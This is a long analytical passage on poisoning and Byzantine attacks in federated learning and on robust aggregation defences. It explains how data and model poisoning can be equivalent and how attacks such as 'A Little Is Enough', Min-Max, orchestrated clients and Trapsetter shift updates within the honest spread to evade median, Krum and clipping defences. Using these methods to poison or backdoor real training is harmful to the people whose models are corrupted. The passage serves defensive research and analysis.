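Bagdasaryan and colleagues found data poisoning much weaker than model poisoning. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that data poisoning can do the same harm under certain conditions.

In a toy federation where nine honest clients each send 1, a malicious tenth client has to send −9 to bring the plain average to 0. If each client's update is just the average of its data, the tenth client can either send a false −9 or invent data that average −9 and then follow the rules, and the server receives the same number either way.

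The theorem itself concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client n keeps its own model, θ_n, and all the clients share a model, ρ. Training minimises

Σ (loss of θ_n on client n's data) + Σ R(ρ, θ_n)

where R is a penalty that grows as a client's model moves away from the shared one. Suppose that an attacker could steer ρ to some target by sending false updates that settle towards a fixed value. Then, for any margin of error, there is a dataset that brings ρ within that margin of the target when the attacker trains on it as agreed. The converse also holds.

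The proof works backwards from the false updates to training data that could produce them. Because the updates converge to a fixed value, the attacker can find a client model that would honestly produce almost the same value. The attacker then makes up inputs and labels them with that model. With enough of these examples, ordinary training recovers the model, which then produces the updates.

This depends on several assumptions. The learning rate must stay constant, and the loss functions must be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training can't get stuck in a separate valley. The most demanding assumption, local PAC* learning, is that any client with enough consistent data will end up with the model that labelled it, whatever the other clients send. Linear and logistic regression satisfy this assumption, but deep networks generally do not, partly because different parameters can compute the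 same function. For a deep network, the theory essentially covers only an attack on the last layer, with the other layers fixed, and only if the attacker can create inputs with the internal representations it needs. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, interprets the result as refuting the view that Byzantine attacks are less dangerous than they look, but the theorem does not go that far for deep networks.

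Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. The attacker's target was a model that reads every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. False updates from one client pushed the shared model to this target against ten honest clients with 6,000 images each. An attack using only false data also worked, with 2,000 invented examples against the 60,000 honest ones. In these attacks, the penalty R was the square of the distance between the client's model and the shared one, which lets a client send an update of any length. When R was the distance itself, which limits the length, the false updates no longer worked.

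The need for valid data may also limit the attacker more than the theory suggests. If every record in the toy federation had to lie between 0 and 5, no valid dataset could average −9. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly note that some false updates to neural networks do not correspond to any valid training data.

The amount of false data matters too. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that, in linear regression, an attacker can reach any target with a single invented example, but its values become enormous as the federation grows, and a simple outlier check could catch it. Examples of normal size avoid this problem, but the number needed rises with the square of the number of clients, so doubling the federation requires about four times as many. Capping how many examples each client may use would therefore make the attack harder, provided the cap applies to the training itself and not just to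 the count the client reports.

### The case that the threat is small

Shejwalkar and colleagues think that much of the research on untargeted attacks exaggerates the danger to federations of phones. Published attacks often assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and published defences allow for as many as 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

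They argue that nobody could assemble such a force at a reasonable cost. An attacker would have to either buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, or rent or build a large botnet (a network of hijacked devices). The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious program compatible with an app that changes frequently. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of phones, but could probably also control the server, in which case no rule for combining updates would help.

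Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put the realistic share of malicious clients at no more than 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients and tested stronger versions of existing attacks. With clipping, or with either of two more elaborate filters, attacks at these shares reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. When model poisoning by 0.1% of clients continued for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping and did not fall with the other filters. Serious damage required much larger shares, such as 10%. Since clipping did about as well as the more elaborate filters, they question whether a phone federation needs more than clipping. They also found that capping the size of each client's dataset was highly effective against data poisoning.

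They go further and claim, on weaker grounds, that even the plain average is robust at realistic shares of malicious clients. Their figures for one task, reading handwritten characters, are inconsistent. In the introduction, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduces accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, but in the results section the loss is about two points. They also scored each attack by the model's highest accuracy in any round, so a model that was good before the attack and ruined afterwards would still score well.

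Plain averaging seems to have held up mainly because malicious clients rarely took part. With 50 clients in a round and 0.01% of the population malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. In the largest production rounds, which have 5,000 clients, 39% would. A single unrestricted update can ruin a plain average, so I don't expect this result to hold for large rounds. The case for clipping doesn't depend on attackers being rare, because clipping limits the damage when one takes part.

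The percentages come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from a count of compromised phones. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, which a government could easily afford if it wanted to influence what people type. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. That assumption is harder to defend for the online platforms that Farhadkhani and colleagues consider. They note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

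### Backdoors and federations of a few institutions

The argument for simple defences does not settle the question of backdoors. The 8 clients out of 80,000 in the Reddit experiment are 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible for model poisoning. But that attack relied on a greatly magnified update, which clipping should stop. The edge-case attacks got past clipping, but they used 0.5% to 1% of clients, at least five times the realistic limit for data poisoning and fifty times the limit for model poisoning.

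In a test closer to realistic conditions, Wang and colleagues varied how often an attacker took part, down to once in 100 rounds, and found that the backdoor still took hold if training lasted long enough. With ten clients per round, as in three of their tasks, the attacker would account for only 0.1% of participations at that rate. This suggests that a small share of attackers slows the planting of an edge-case backdoor but does not prevent it, and a phone keyboard that trains continuously would give attackers time.

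A federation of institutions can't rely on an attacker being only a small share of its members. One malicious member is 1% of a group of 100 and 10% of a group of ten. All the members usually take part in every round, so the attacker can act in each one.

The equivalence theorem allowed Farhadkhani and colleagues to extend a known limit on robust training to data poisoning. If F of N clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee to keep the shared model closer to the average of the honest clients' preferred models than

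F / (N − F) × the largest disagreement between two honest clients

The factor is about 0.1% with one attacker among 1,000 clients, 1/9 (11%) with one among ten, and 43% with three among ten. If half or more of the clients are malicious, no guarantee of this kind is possible. The limit matters most when the honest clients differ widely, as a children's clinic and a general hospital might.

Shejwalkar and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about training among institutions, where they report that data poisoning was completely ineffective, even against the plain average. But the poisoned data in their study comes from an institution's users, such as a bank's customers, not from an institution that falsifies its own records. They did not test model poisoning among institutions because they think it unlikely that members bound by contract, with professionally maintained software, would break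 the agreement or let an intruder stay in their systems for long. That argument is reasonable for outsiders and for conspiracies between members, but less reassuring about one dishonest employee who already runs the training program at a hospital.

### Recent attacks and real incidents

Work from 2026 has done more to make attackers harder to detect than to reduce the number they need. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) still cites about 20% of clients as the usual requirement for a successful untargeted attack, which would be 200,000 phones in a federation of a million. Its attack removes the need for coordination, because each compromised client works out its own harmful update from the models it has received, without contacting the others or knowing which defence the server uses. The attack got past eight defences in the paper's experiments. This addresses the objection that a botnet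 is expensive to run and easy to detect, but the attacker still has to infect the phones. Fake clients on emulated devices would be cheaper, but they have to pass any checks the operator makes on new clients.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) use data poisoning in *PoiCGAN* because it requires less access. Their generative network makes false training images that cause an industrial inspection model to mistake one class for another. They report a success rate 83.97% higher than that of earlier methods, while accuracy on the main task falls by less than 8.87%. A factory could well notice a loss near the top of that range, so the attack may be easier to detect than an edge-case backdoor.

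The researchers obtained all of these results with simulated clients, usually using public datasets, and did not attack any deployed federated system. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical malware attack on a production system such as Google's keyboard. They cite as precedents Triada, Joker and Stuxnet, three real malware campaigns that were unrelated to federated training but show that malicious software can spread widely or select its targets without attracting notice.

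The experiments therefore do not show how often such attacks happen, if they happen at all. A lack of public reports would not prove that they are rare or absent, because a successful backdoor leaves average accuracy almost unchanged, and with secure aggregation the operator could not trace the backdoor to the client that sent it.

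## Judging updates by their distance from the others

An operator who cannot tell which client planted a backdoor can still limit any one client's effect on the model. The most common method compares the updates in each round and gives little or no weight to those far from the rest. The server needs no test data and no knowledge of the clients' files, but it must see each update separately.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one client can make a weighted average, including a plain one, come out at any value if its weight is not zero and it knows the other updates. The attacker that sent −9 to cancel nine honest updates of 1 was a simple case of this.

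### Five rules and six updates

Suppose five honest clients want to change a parameter by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a sixth sends −10. The honest clients' average is 1.0, but the average of all six is −0.83, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Five common rules limit the damage. In the formulas below, N clients take part and F of them are malicious or faulty.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the values it has received for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if N is even. Here the middle two are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95.

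The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The server removes a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the remaining (1 − 2β)N. If it removes one value at each end, −10 and 1.2 drop out, and the average of the other four is again 0.95.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. Each update x_i gets a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖²

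The sum runs over the N − F − 2 updates closest to x_i, and ‖ ‖ stands for geometric length. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the others. The sum must include only near neighbours. If it ran over all the updates, two attackers could join the five honest clients and send −104 and −16.5. The average of all seven updates would then be −16.5, and the server would choose it because an average minimises the sum of squared distances. Under Krum, the server discards −16.5 because it has no close neighbours and so gets a high score.

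Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead of relying on one. A common choice is m = N − F.

Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones before averaging:

clipped x_i = x_i × min(1, c / ‖x_i‖)

Here c is the maximum update length the operator allows. The rule compares each update with zero, not with the other clients' updates. With c = 1.2, the update of −10 becomes −1.2.

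The table gives the results for the six updates, and for a second case in which the sixth client sends 0.8. The Krum figures use a later version of the method, from *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), in which each score counts one more neighbour.

| Rule | Sixth update is −10 | Sixth update is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.83 | 0.97 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
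| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging five updates | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Mean after clipping to 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The median and the trimmed mean give 0.95 in both cases. They limit the harm that the sixth client can do in a round, but they don't detect attacks, so the operator can't tell from the result whether that client sent a crude attack or an update that an honest client might have sent.

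Krum and Multi-Krum handle the attacker's update of −10 perfectly but do worse with the update of 0.8. This second 0.8 shifts the centre of the group, so Multi-Krum keeps the attacker's update and discards the honest 1.2. In this case the plain mean comes closer to the honest average than any of the four rules that compare clients with one another.

Small errors can also add up. An attacker that lowers a parameter by 0.05 in every round has lowered it by 5 after 100 rounds, if nothing corrects the drift. Honest clients' updates often will correct it once the model fits their data less well. But these clients have no reason to reverse a change that doesn't affect their own examples, such as a backdoor on rare inputs.

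### How much error the rules allow

If fewer than half the clients are bad, the median of each parameter lies between the lowest and the highest honest value. The same is true of the trimmed mean if there are no more bad clients than values cut at each end. An operator who cuts one value at each end and faces two attackers has no protection, since one of the false values stays in the average.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how the error in the learned parameters depends on the amount of data. They assumed that every client holds n examples from the same distribution and that a share α of the clients is Byzantine. For strongly convex problems, where the loss forms a steep bowl with a single lowest point, no method can have an error below roughly

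α/√n + 1/√(nN)

The term 1/√(nN) is ordinary sampling error, which would exist without any attack, and α/√n is the attackers' contribution. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and 10% of clients Byzantine, both terms equal 0.001, so the attack about doubles the error. (These figures ignore constants.)

The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median's error has an extra term of 1/n, which is negligible in a federation of that kind but not in one made up of phones. If 10,000 phones hold 100 examples each, 1/n is 0.01, ten times the ordinary sampling error.

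The formula leaves out the number of parameters, d. Under weaker assumptions about the honest updates, rules that treat each parameter separately can have an error √d times that of the best methods, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000. An error of 0.05 is small in one parameter, but the same error in each of a million parameters adds up to a change of length 50.

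Krum works on whole updates, and its original guarantee concerns direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if 2F + 2 < N, the chosen update points on average in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, which is the change that honest clients would make if they had unlimited data. This requires honest updates to be independent estimates of that gradient, and accurate ones. Their typical distance from it must be less than 1/η of its length, where

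η = √( 2 × ( N − F + [F(N − F − 2) + F²(N − F − 1)] / (N − 2F − 2) ) )

With two bad clients among 20, η is about 7, so honest updates may differ from the gradient by no more than a seventh of its length. With nine bad clients among 25, the limit is about one twenty-fourth. Clients can reduce the noise by using more examples per step, but the gradient shrinks as training converges, which makes the condition harder to meet.

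More recent theory measures the error directly. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible value of

‖result − honest average‖² / (mean squared distance of honest updates from their average)

whatever the updates are and whoever is honest. No rule can have a coefficient below F/(N − 2F). The formulas that Bareilles and colleagues give lead to these ranges:

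| | 2 bad clients among 20 | 9 bad clients among 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest coefficient any rule could have | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Multi-Krum with m = N − F | 0.5 to 2.6 | 1.3 to 11.9 |
| Krum | 1.0 to 6.6 | 3.0 to 13.3 |

Taking the square roots of these figures gives distances. With two bad clients among 20, the distance between Multi-Krum's result and the honest average is at most 1.6 times the typical honest deviation. With nine among 25, the proven limit is about 3.5 times.

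Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved a bound under a different definition of robustness, for its own version of Multi-Krum, which tolerates any share of bad clients below one half. For Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gave an upper bound of 6(1 + F/(N − 2F)), or 6.75 for two bad clients among 20, so the new bound of 6.6 is only a slight improvement. The gain for Multi-Krum is larger, which is consistent with Bareilles and colleagues' finding that practitioners prefer it.

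One of their constructions shows how a rule can bound the error without identifying the malicious clients. Of 20 clients, sixteen send 0, two send −1 and two send 0.99. Multi-Krum discards the −1s, which lie slightly further out, and averages the rest to get 0.11. If the clients that sent −1 were the honest pair, the right answer would be −0.11. The server can't tell from the values which pair is honest, but the error is at most 0.22.

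Clipping gives a simpler guarantee. Each client can contribute at most c/N to the average, so F bad clients together contribute at most cF/N. This bound holds for any F, but it offers little protection when most clients are bad. The operator doesn't need to estimate F but must choose c, and setting it too low also slows learning from honest clients.

### Attacks inside the honest spread

Rules that discard outliers work best against attackers that send outliers. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, asked instead how far an attacker could shift every parameter without standing out. Their method against the median and the trimmed mean has three steps:

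1. The attackers estimate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter. They can do this from the data on the clients they control, if honest clients hold similar data.
2. They count how many honest clients they need on their side to form a majority. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, they need two.
3. They all send μ + zσ, with z chosen so that about two honest clients will happen to lie even further out.

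Those two honest values and the 24 false ones then make up 26 of the 50, so the median is the attackers' value. Baruch and colleagues calculate z as 1.75 here, but they divide by all 50 clients, when only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond the attackers. Dividing by 26 gives a z of about 1.43, still a large shift if applied to every parameter in every round.

The attackers make up 48% of the clients, so they would have shifted the plain mean by 0.48 × 1.43σ, or about 0.7σ, which is about half as far as they shift the median.

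Krum fails for a different reason. Suppose honest updates vary independently around their mean in each of d parameters, with variance σ². The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ², because both contain noise. A false update that shifts every parameter of the mean by zσ and adds no noise is at a squared distance of about (1 + z²)dσ² from an honest one. If z is 0.5, this is 1.25dσ², so the false update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, and Krum will tend to choose it. Krum uses only the update it chooses, so one false update is enough.

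Attackers can push the model in the same direction in every round, whereas honest clients' deviations point in many directions and largely cancel over time. In experiments by Baruch and colleagues, 20% malicious clients were enough to cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%. The same share could instead plant backdoors in models for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without reducing ordinary accuracy. The attack also defeated Bulyan, a rule that selects updates with Krum and then applies a form of trimmed mean.

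Later attacks tailor the distortion more closely to the rule. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 attack by Fang and colleagues that adjusts its strength for each parameter to get past rules such as the median. Another attack, called Min-Max, starts from the honest average and moves as far as it can in a harmful direction without being further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the example, the five honest updates differ by at most 0.4, so the lowest value the attacker can send is 0.8, shown as the sixth update in the second column of the table. No distance threshold could exclude this update without also excluding an honest client.

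In the terms of Manheim and Garrabrant, this is adversarial Goodhart. The server limits the distance, but the attackers still choose the direction.

### Using earlier rounds

In 2021 Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a defence that uses the consistency of honest updates over time. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, set out its formulas. Each client sends its momentum, a running average of its updates:

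new momentum = (1 − β) × current update + β × old momentum

With β at 0.9, the current update makes up a tenth of the average, and the weight of earlier ones gradually fades. If the noise in honest updates is independent from round to round, averaging reduces their spread to about 23% of its original size, since √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23. Honest values that ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 would then range from about 0.95 to 1.05. An attacker trying to stay within that range could deviate less than a quarter as far as before.

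The server also clips each momentum, m, to within a radius ρ of a reference, r, that it carries over from earlier rounds:

clipped m = r + min(1, ρ / ‖m − r‖) × (m − r)

It then averages the results. Suppose the reference is 1.0 and the radius is 0.1. Even without momentum, the six updates from the example become 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and, for the −10, 0.9. Their average is 0.98, which is closer to the honest average of 1.0 than the median was. Clipping around zero would need a radius of at least 1.2 to leave the honest updates unchanged.

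The method depends on a sound reference, but attackers may have influenced that reference in earlier rounds. It also needs clients that take part repeatedly. A phone that takes part only once has no momentum to send, so the defence suits a federation of hospitals much better than a keyboard app. Averaging over rounds removes random noise but not lasting differences between clients' data.

An attacker can use momentum too. Yue and colleagues tested relocated orthogonal perturbation, an attack that estimates the current momentum and adds a component at right angles to it. The false update steadily pulls training sideways rather than pushing directly against its current direction. In federations of 30 clients with differing data, centred clipping failed completely against this attack on all three tasks, although it had resisted some other attacks.

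### The case against distance

Raynal and Troncoso argue that no adjustment will make the approach work, because distance is a poor proxy for malice. They define two games. In the robustness game, a challenger prepares a benign update and a malicious one and shows the player one of them, and the player must decide which kind it is. The player has some data of its own and may have other information, such as other clients' updates. A player that uses distance calls the update benign if it lies within a threshold δ of some reference update.

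In the learning game, the player has only its own data and must produce a model whose loss is within ε of the best possible. A player that can already do this has little to gain from collaboration.

By their theorem, if a player that uses distance wins the robustness game every time, it can also win the learning game, however small ε is. So a client that could filter updates perfectly by distance would not need anyone else's updates.

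In the proof sketch, perfect filtering requires a reference and a threshold δ such that every update within δ of the reference is benign and every update beyond it is malicious. Raynal and Troncoso say that choosing such a reference and threshold takes the same knowledge as telling helpful updates from harmful ones. The player can therefore search inside the threshold for updates that improve its model, and build a good model from them. The search might take impossibly long, but the theorem does not account for computing time.

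Knowing which updates are harmless is not the same as knowing which are useful. An update of zero harms nobody but teaches the model nothing, so a player could recognise every harmless update and still not know which ones to use. The claim that the two kinds of knowledge are the same appears in the proof sketch without a derivation.

The player also has different information in the two games. In the robustness game, a server may see all the clients' updates, and Multi-Krum judges each one by comparing it with the others. In the learning game, the player has only its own data. If a server filtered well using a hundred hospitals' updates, that would not show it could train the model without the hospitals.

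Even if the proof is sound, it covers only perfect discrimination between honest and malicious updates. It does not apply to a rule that is wrong about one update in a hundred, or that moves a parameter by 0.95 instead of 1.0. The median is not meant to identify attackers. It allows some error but limits the size of that error, as do the guarantees of Bareilles and colleagues.

Raynal and Troncoso reply that limited errors accumulate. An attacker that stays within δ in each round can move the model by up to δ × τ in τ rounds, so the threshold only delays the attack. Honest clients' updates will usually counteract some of this drift. How much a limit on error helps probably depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker that wants to ruin the model for everyone has to overcome the honest clients in every round, while one that plants a backdoor on inputs the honest clients don't have mostly needs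 enough rounds.

### The experiments behind the argument

Raynal and Troncoso also tested three distance-based rules on MNIST, with eighteen honest users and two malicious ones training for 50 epochs. The rules were Multi-Krum; RoFL, which limits the length of updates; and self-centred clipping, in which users exchange updates directly and each one shortens any update that is too far from its own. The attackers tried to set all the model's parameters to zero by sending an update designed to cancel everyone else's.

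When the users' data differed, no user learned anything under any of the three rules, and with Multi-Krum the attackers came close to full control. When the data was similar, users learned, but the model still moved slowly towards the attackers' target. Raynal and Troncoso extrapolate from this trend and expect that the attack would eventually have succeeded.

The Multi-Krum result is surprising because an update that cancels 18 others should be much longer than any of them. Multi-Krum should therefore discard it, as it does the −10 in the six-update example. Until someone repeats the experiment, it seems safer to rely on the clipping results, because the mechanism there is clear.

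For self-centred clipping, they tried three thresholds:

| Threshold | Learning without an attack | Progress of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No gain in accuracy within 50 epochs | Very slow |
| 1 | Some gain, short of the best accuracy | Partial influence over the model |
| 5 | Fast | Almost full control just before epoch 50 |

The threshold therefore controls how quickly honest users learn from one another and how quickly an attacker can take over. None of the three values tested gave both good learning and good protection. However, only three values were tested, on one simple task, so a value between 1 and 5, or a threshold that changes during training, might still be a better compromise.

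The proposal for self-centred clipping includes a changing threshold. Each user sets it to the root mean square distance between its own update and everyone's updates, so the threshold adapts to the current spread. But the attackers' updates count towards that spread. Raynal and Troncoso had the attackers send updates intended to increase disagreement, found that the average threshold almost tripled, and concluded that the attack could then proceed three times as fast.

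In the six-update example, the client that sends 1.0 would set a threshold of 0.14 if only the five honest clients took part. Including the −10 raises the threshold to 4.5. A threshold based on the median distance would be much harder to inflate, because one extreme value hardly moves a median, but attackers whose updates fall within the honest spread would still pass.

Two further tests imitate published applications. In one, ten users, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. Under all three rules, the final model told every patient that they did not have diabetes. Its error rate was 32%, because most patients in the test data were healthy. The study that Raynal and Troncoso imitated reported the same error rate as its best result, so an operator who watched only the error rate would not have noticed the attack.

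In the other test, 11 cars learned to steer from photographs of the road, and one car was malicious. With Multi-Krum and RoFL, the model always steered straight ahead. Its error was about 0.25, against 0.107 in the original study. Some of the difference may come from shorter training, since this study trained for 300 epochs and the original for 3,000.

Raynal and Troncoso reach a similar conclusion about rules that test each update on data. They did not analyse rules that combine distance with testing, but they doubt that combining them would avoid the problem.

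### Results from 2026

Shome and Eiers (2026) show in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* how much the ranking of rules depends on the attack. They simulated 25 clients, nine of them malicious, with similar data at each client. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Rule | Baruch and colleagues' attack | Reversed updates | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
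|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 52.3 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Median | 34.8 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 13.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 23.7 | 48.0 | 17.7 | 57.4 |
| Bulyan | 23.7 | 43.8 | 10.1 | 31.8 |
| DnC | 57.3 | 51.3 | 58.8 | 54.3 |
| CRAFT | 58.8 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 56.7 |

In the reversal attack, malicious clients send the honest average multiplied by −10. PoisonedFL keeps its false updates consistent over many rounds.

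As expected from the arithmetic, the plain mean did better than the median, the trimmed mean or Krum against Baruch and colleagues' attack. Under Min-Max, the trimmed mean did slightly better than the plain mean, but none of these four rules exceeded 22%. Krum did well against updates that were plainly different from the others, but badly against those designed to stay close to them. Bulyan also did poorly, but its guarantee covers fewer than a quarter of the clients, which means five attackers in a federation of 25. It faced nine, so its results are not a fair test of that guarantee.

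The median can fail against reversed updates, extreme as they are, because they shift it towards one end of the honest values. With nine of 25 values at one end, the median is the fourth of the 16 honest values, counting from that end. If honest clients disagree a lot about a parameter, that value can have the wrong sign. The median then stays within the honest range, as guaranteed, but moves the model backwards.

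DnC, short for "divide and conquer", finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the updates furthest along it. It was the strongest of the older rules, but the operator has to specify how many clients are malicious. Shome and Eiers propose CRAFT, a defence that does not need this number. The server compresses each update, decompresses it, and measures what has changed, for example how many values have become almost zero. It gives most weight to updates that change in a similar way to the majority, then takes a weighted median. Across three datasets and six attacks, CRAFT had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 settings and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others.

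This is promising, but it still relies on distance, now between the updates' responses to compression, and an attacker can learn to imitate those responses too. Shome and Eiers tested one attacker that knew the defence. It could run CRAFT on each candidate to choose the strength of a reversal attack, but it could not look for a different kind of attack. On CIFAR-10 it did little more harm than the ordinary version, while on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the loss of accuracy was larger. An attacker free to design updates that compress normally would be a much harder test. Shome and Eiers also left out backdoors and assumed that honest clients have similar data.

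An attack can be much more effective when the attacker knows the defence. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients first send their updates to a coordinating server of their own. The attacker knows which defence the federation uses, so this server can simulate it and adjust the updates until they should pass. The server has no access to honest updates, so it estimates them from what its own clients would have sent if they had not been malicious. The attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 92.62% to 9.22% against MUD-HoG, a defence that examines each client's history.

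Shaaban and colleagues also propose a detector that compares a client's current update with its earlier ones, and a method for rebuilding the model from stored updates. Together these restored accuracy to about 90%, using at most a twentieth of the resources needed for retraining. How much this result shows about the defence depends on whether the attackers could simulate the new detector as they had the old one.

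Zhang and colleagues assume a less informed opponent. Their attackers may share updates and may behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust, but they do not know how the server filters updates. The server has at least two clients that it knows are honest. It reduces every update to the two directions in which the updates vary most, looks for clusters, and uses the known clients to identify the honest cluster. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of news-reading records, including when malicious clients are numerous. An attacker that knew the method could try to hide its changes in the directions that the server ignores, which number in the millions for a large model.

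Yue and colleagues found that no existing defence they tried was reliable against every attack, so they let the server use several. In one version, the server tries each defence in every round and keeps the result that scores best on 100 test examples. In another, it feeds the results of several defences into a final filter. Both versions kept the average loss of accuracy across the attacks they tested well below 10 percentage points, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious.

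They then designed an attack, Trapsetter, to challenge these combined defences. It searches for a model that lies close to the honest one but performs badly, and steers training towards it. They report that it increases the impact of attacks by 5% to 15% over earlier methods. Because the attacker's model is already close to the honest one, a tighter limit on distance may not stop the attack.

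## When honest but unusual data looks like an attack

A tighter limit on distance also shuts out more honest clients. Suppose ten clients train a model, and nine of them send an update of 1.0 for one parameter. The tenth, a clinic that treats patients with a rare disease, sends −2.0. The plain mean is 0.7 and the median is 1.0. If the clinic is honest, 0.7 is the right answer, and the median leaves out its patients. If the tenth client is an attacker that made up the −2.0, the right answer is 1.0, and the mean lets the attacker reduce the change by 30%.

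The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only the updates must give the same result in both. That result will miss either 0.7 or 1.0 by at least 0.15. A result of 0.85 minimises the larger error, but it is off by 0.15 in both cases.

### A limit on every rule

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this ambiguity into a theorem. It uses two quantities. The share of bad clients is δ, and ζ² is a limit on how much the honest clients differ:

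average of ‖g_i − g‖² over the honest clients ≤ ζ²

Here g_i is the gradient that client i would compute from all its data, and g is the average for the honest clients. Training has succeeded when g is zero, because the honest clients as a group then have nothing left to correct. The theorem states that for any training method there is a federation in which the finished model still has

‖g‖² ≥ δζ²/4

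The proof compares two federations. In the first, everyone is honest, but a share δ of the clients differ from the rest by ζ/√δ. The right answer is the average over all clients, which this minority moves away from the majority by δ × ζ/√δ = ζ√δ. In the second, the minority are attackers who send what the unusual clients would have sent, so the right answer is the majority's. The server cannot tell the two federations apart, so it produces the same model for both. Since the right answers are ζ√δ apart, the model's error in at least one federation is ζ√δ/2 or more, which makes the squared error at least δζ²/4.

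The clinic is an example of this construction. It differs from the others by 3.0 and δ is 0.1, which corresponds to a ζ² of 0.9. (The actual mean squared difference is 0.81, within that limit.) The formula gives 0.0225, or 0.15².

More rounds or more computing power would not overcome this limit, which applies even to simple bowl-shaped losses. Reducing the attackers' share from 10% to 1% cuts the smallest possible error only by a factor of about three. But the theorem assumes that the server knows nothing about the clients beyond what they send. Testing the model on patients with the rare disease, or sending an engineer to visit the clinic, might well show whether the clinic is honest.

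Karimireddy and colleagues also describe an exception. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, the best model leaves the clinic with nothing to correct either. Honest updates then become more alike as training goes on, and attackers stand out. The theorem for this case requires the honest clients' mean squared difference to be at most B²‖g‖², with

B² < 1/(60cδ)

where c is a constant that depends on the rule. For the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, the proof gives a c of at least 16. With 10% bad clients, honest updates may then typically differ from their average by only a tenth of its length. In the clinic example they differ by 1.3 times its length.

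In experiments, larger networks did lower B², so the exception may matter more in practice than the constants suggest. But it cannot help where honest clients contradict each other, such as when two hospitals label the same case differently, because no model can fit both labels.

### Errors that a rule could avoid

Many rules make much larger errors than the theorem requires. Suppose that three of the ten clients are clinics that send −2.0, the other seven send 1.0, and the operator is sure that at most one client is malicious. The honest average is 0.1 if nobody is malicious, 0.33 if one of the clinics is, and 0 if one of the other seven is. The median is still 1.0, which is far from all three.

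Karimireddy and colleagues found the same weakness in federations without any attackers. They sorted handwritten digits by label and divided them among 24 clients, so most clients held only one or two digits, and they made each digit about half as common as the one before. Aggregating with the plain mean gave 98.8% accuracy, but using the median gave only 80.4%. The test set had the same imbalance, so a model that recognised only the three most common digits would have scored about 87%. A model can therefore reach 80% or 90% accuracy while failing on most of the ten digits.

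An attacker can exploit this weakness without sending anything unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues devised the mimic attack, in which all the malicious clients copy one honest client. Suppose six honest clients send +1 and five send −1, so the median is +1. If two attackers copy one of the clients sending −1, the median becomes −1. No filter can single out the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest update.

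### Bucketing and mixing

Bucketing is the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose. The server does the following in each round:

1. It shuffles the updates and divides them at random into small groups, or buckets, usually pairs.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

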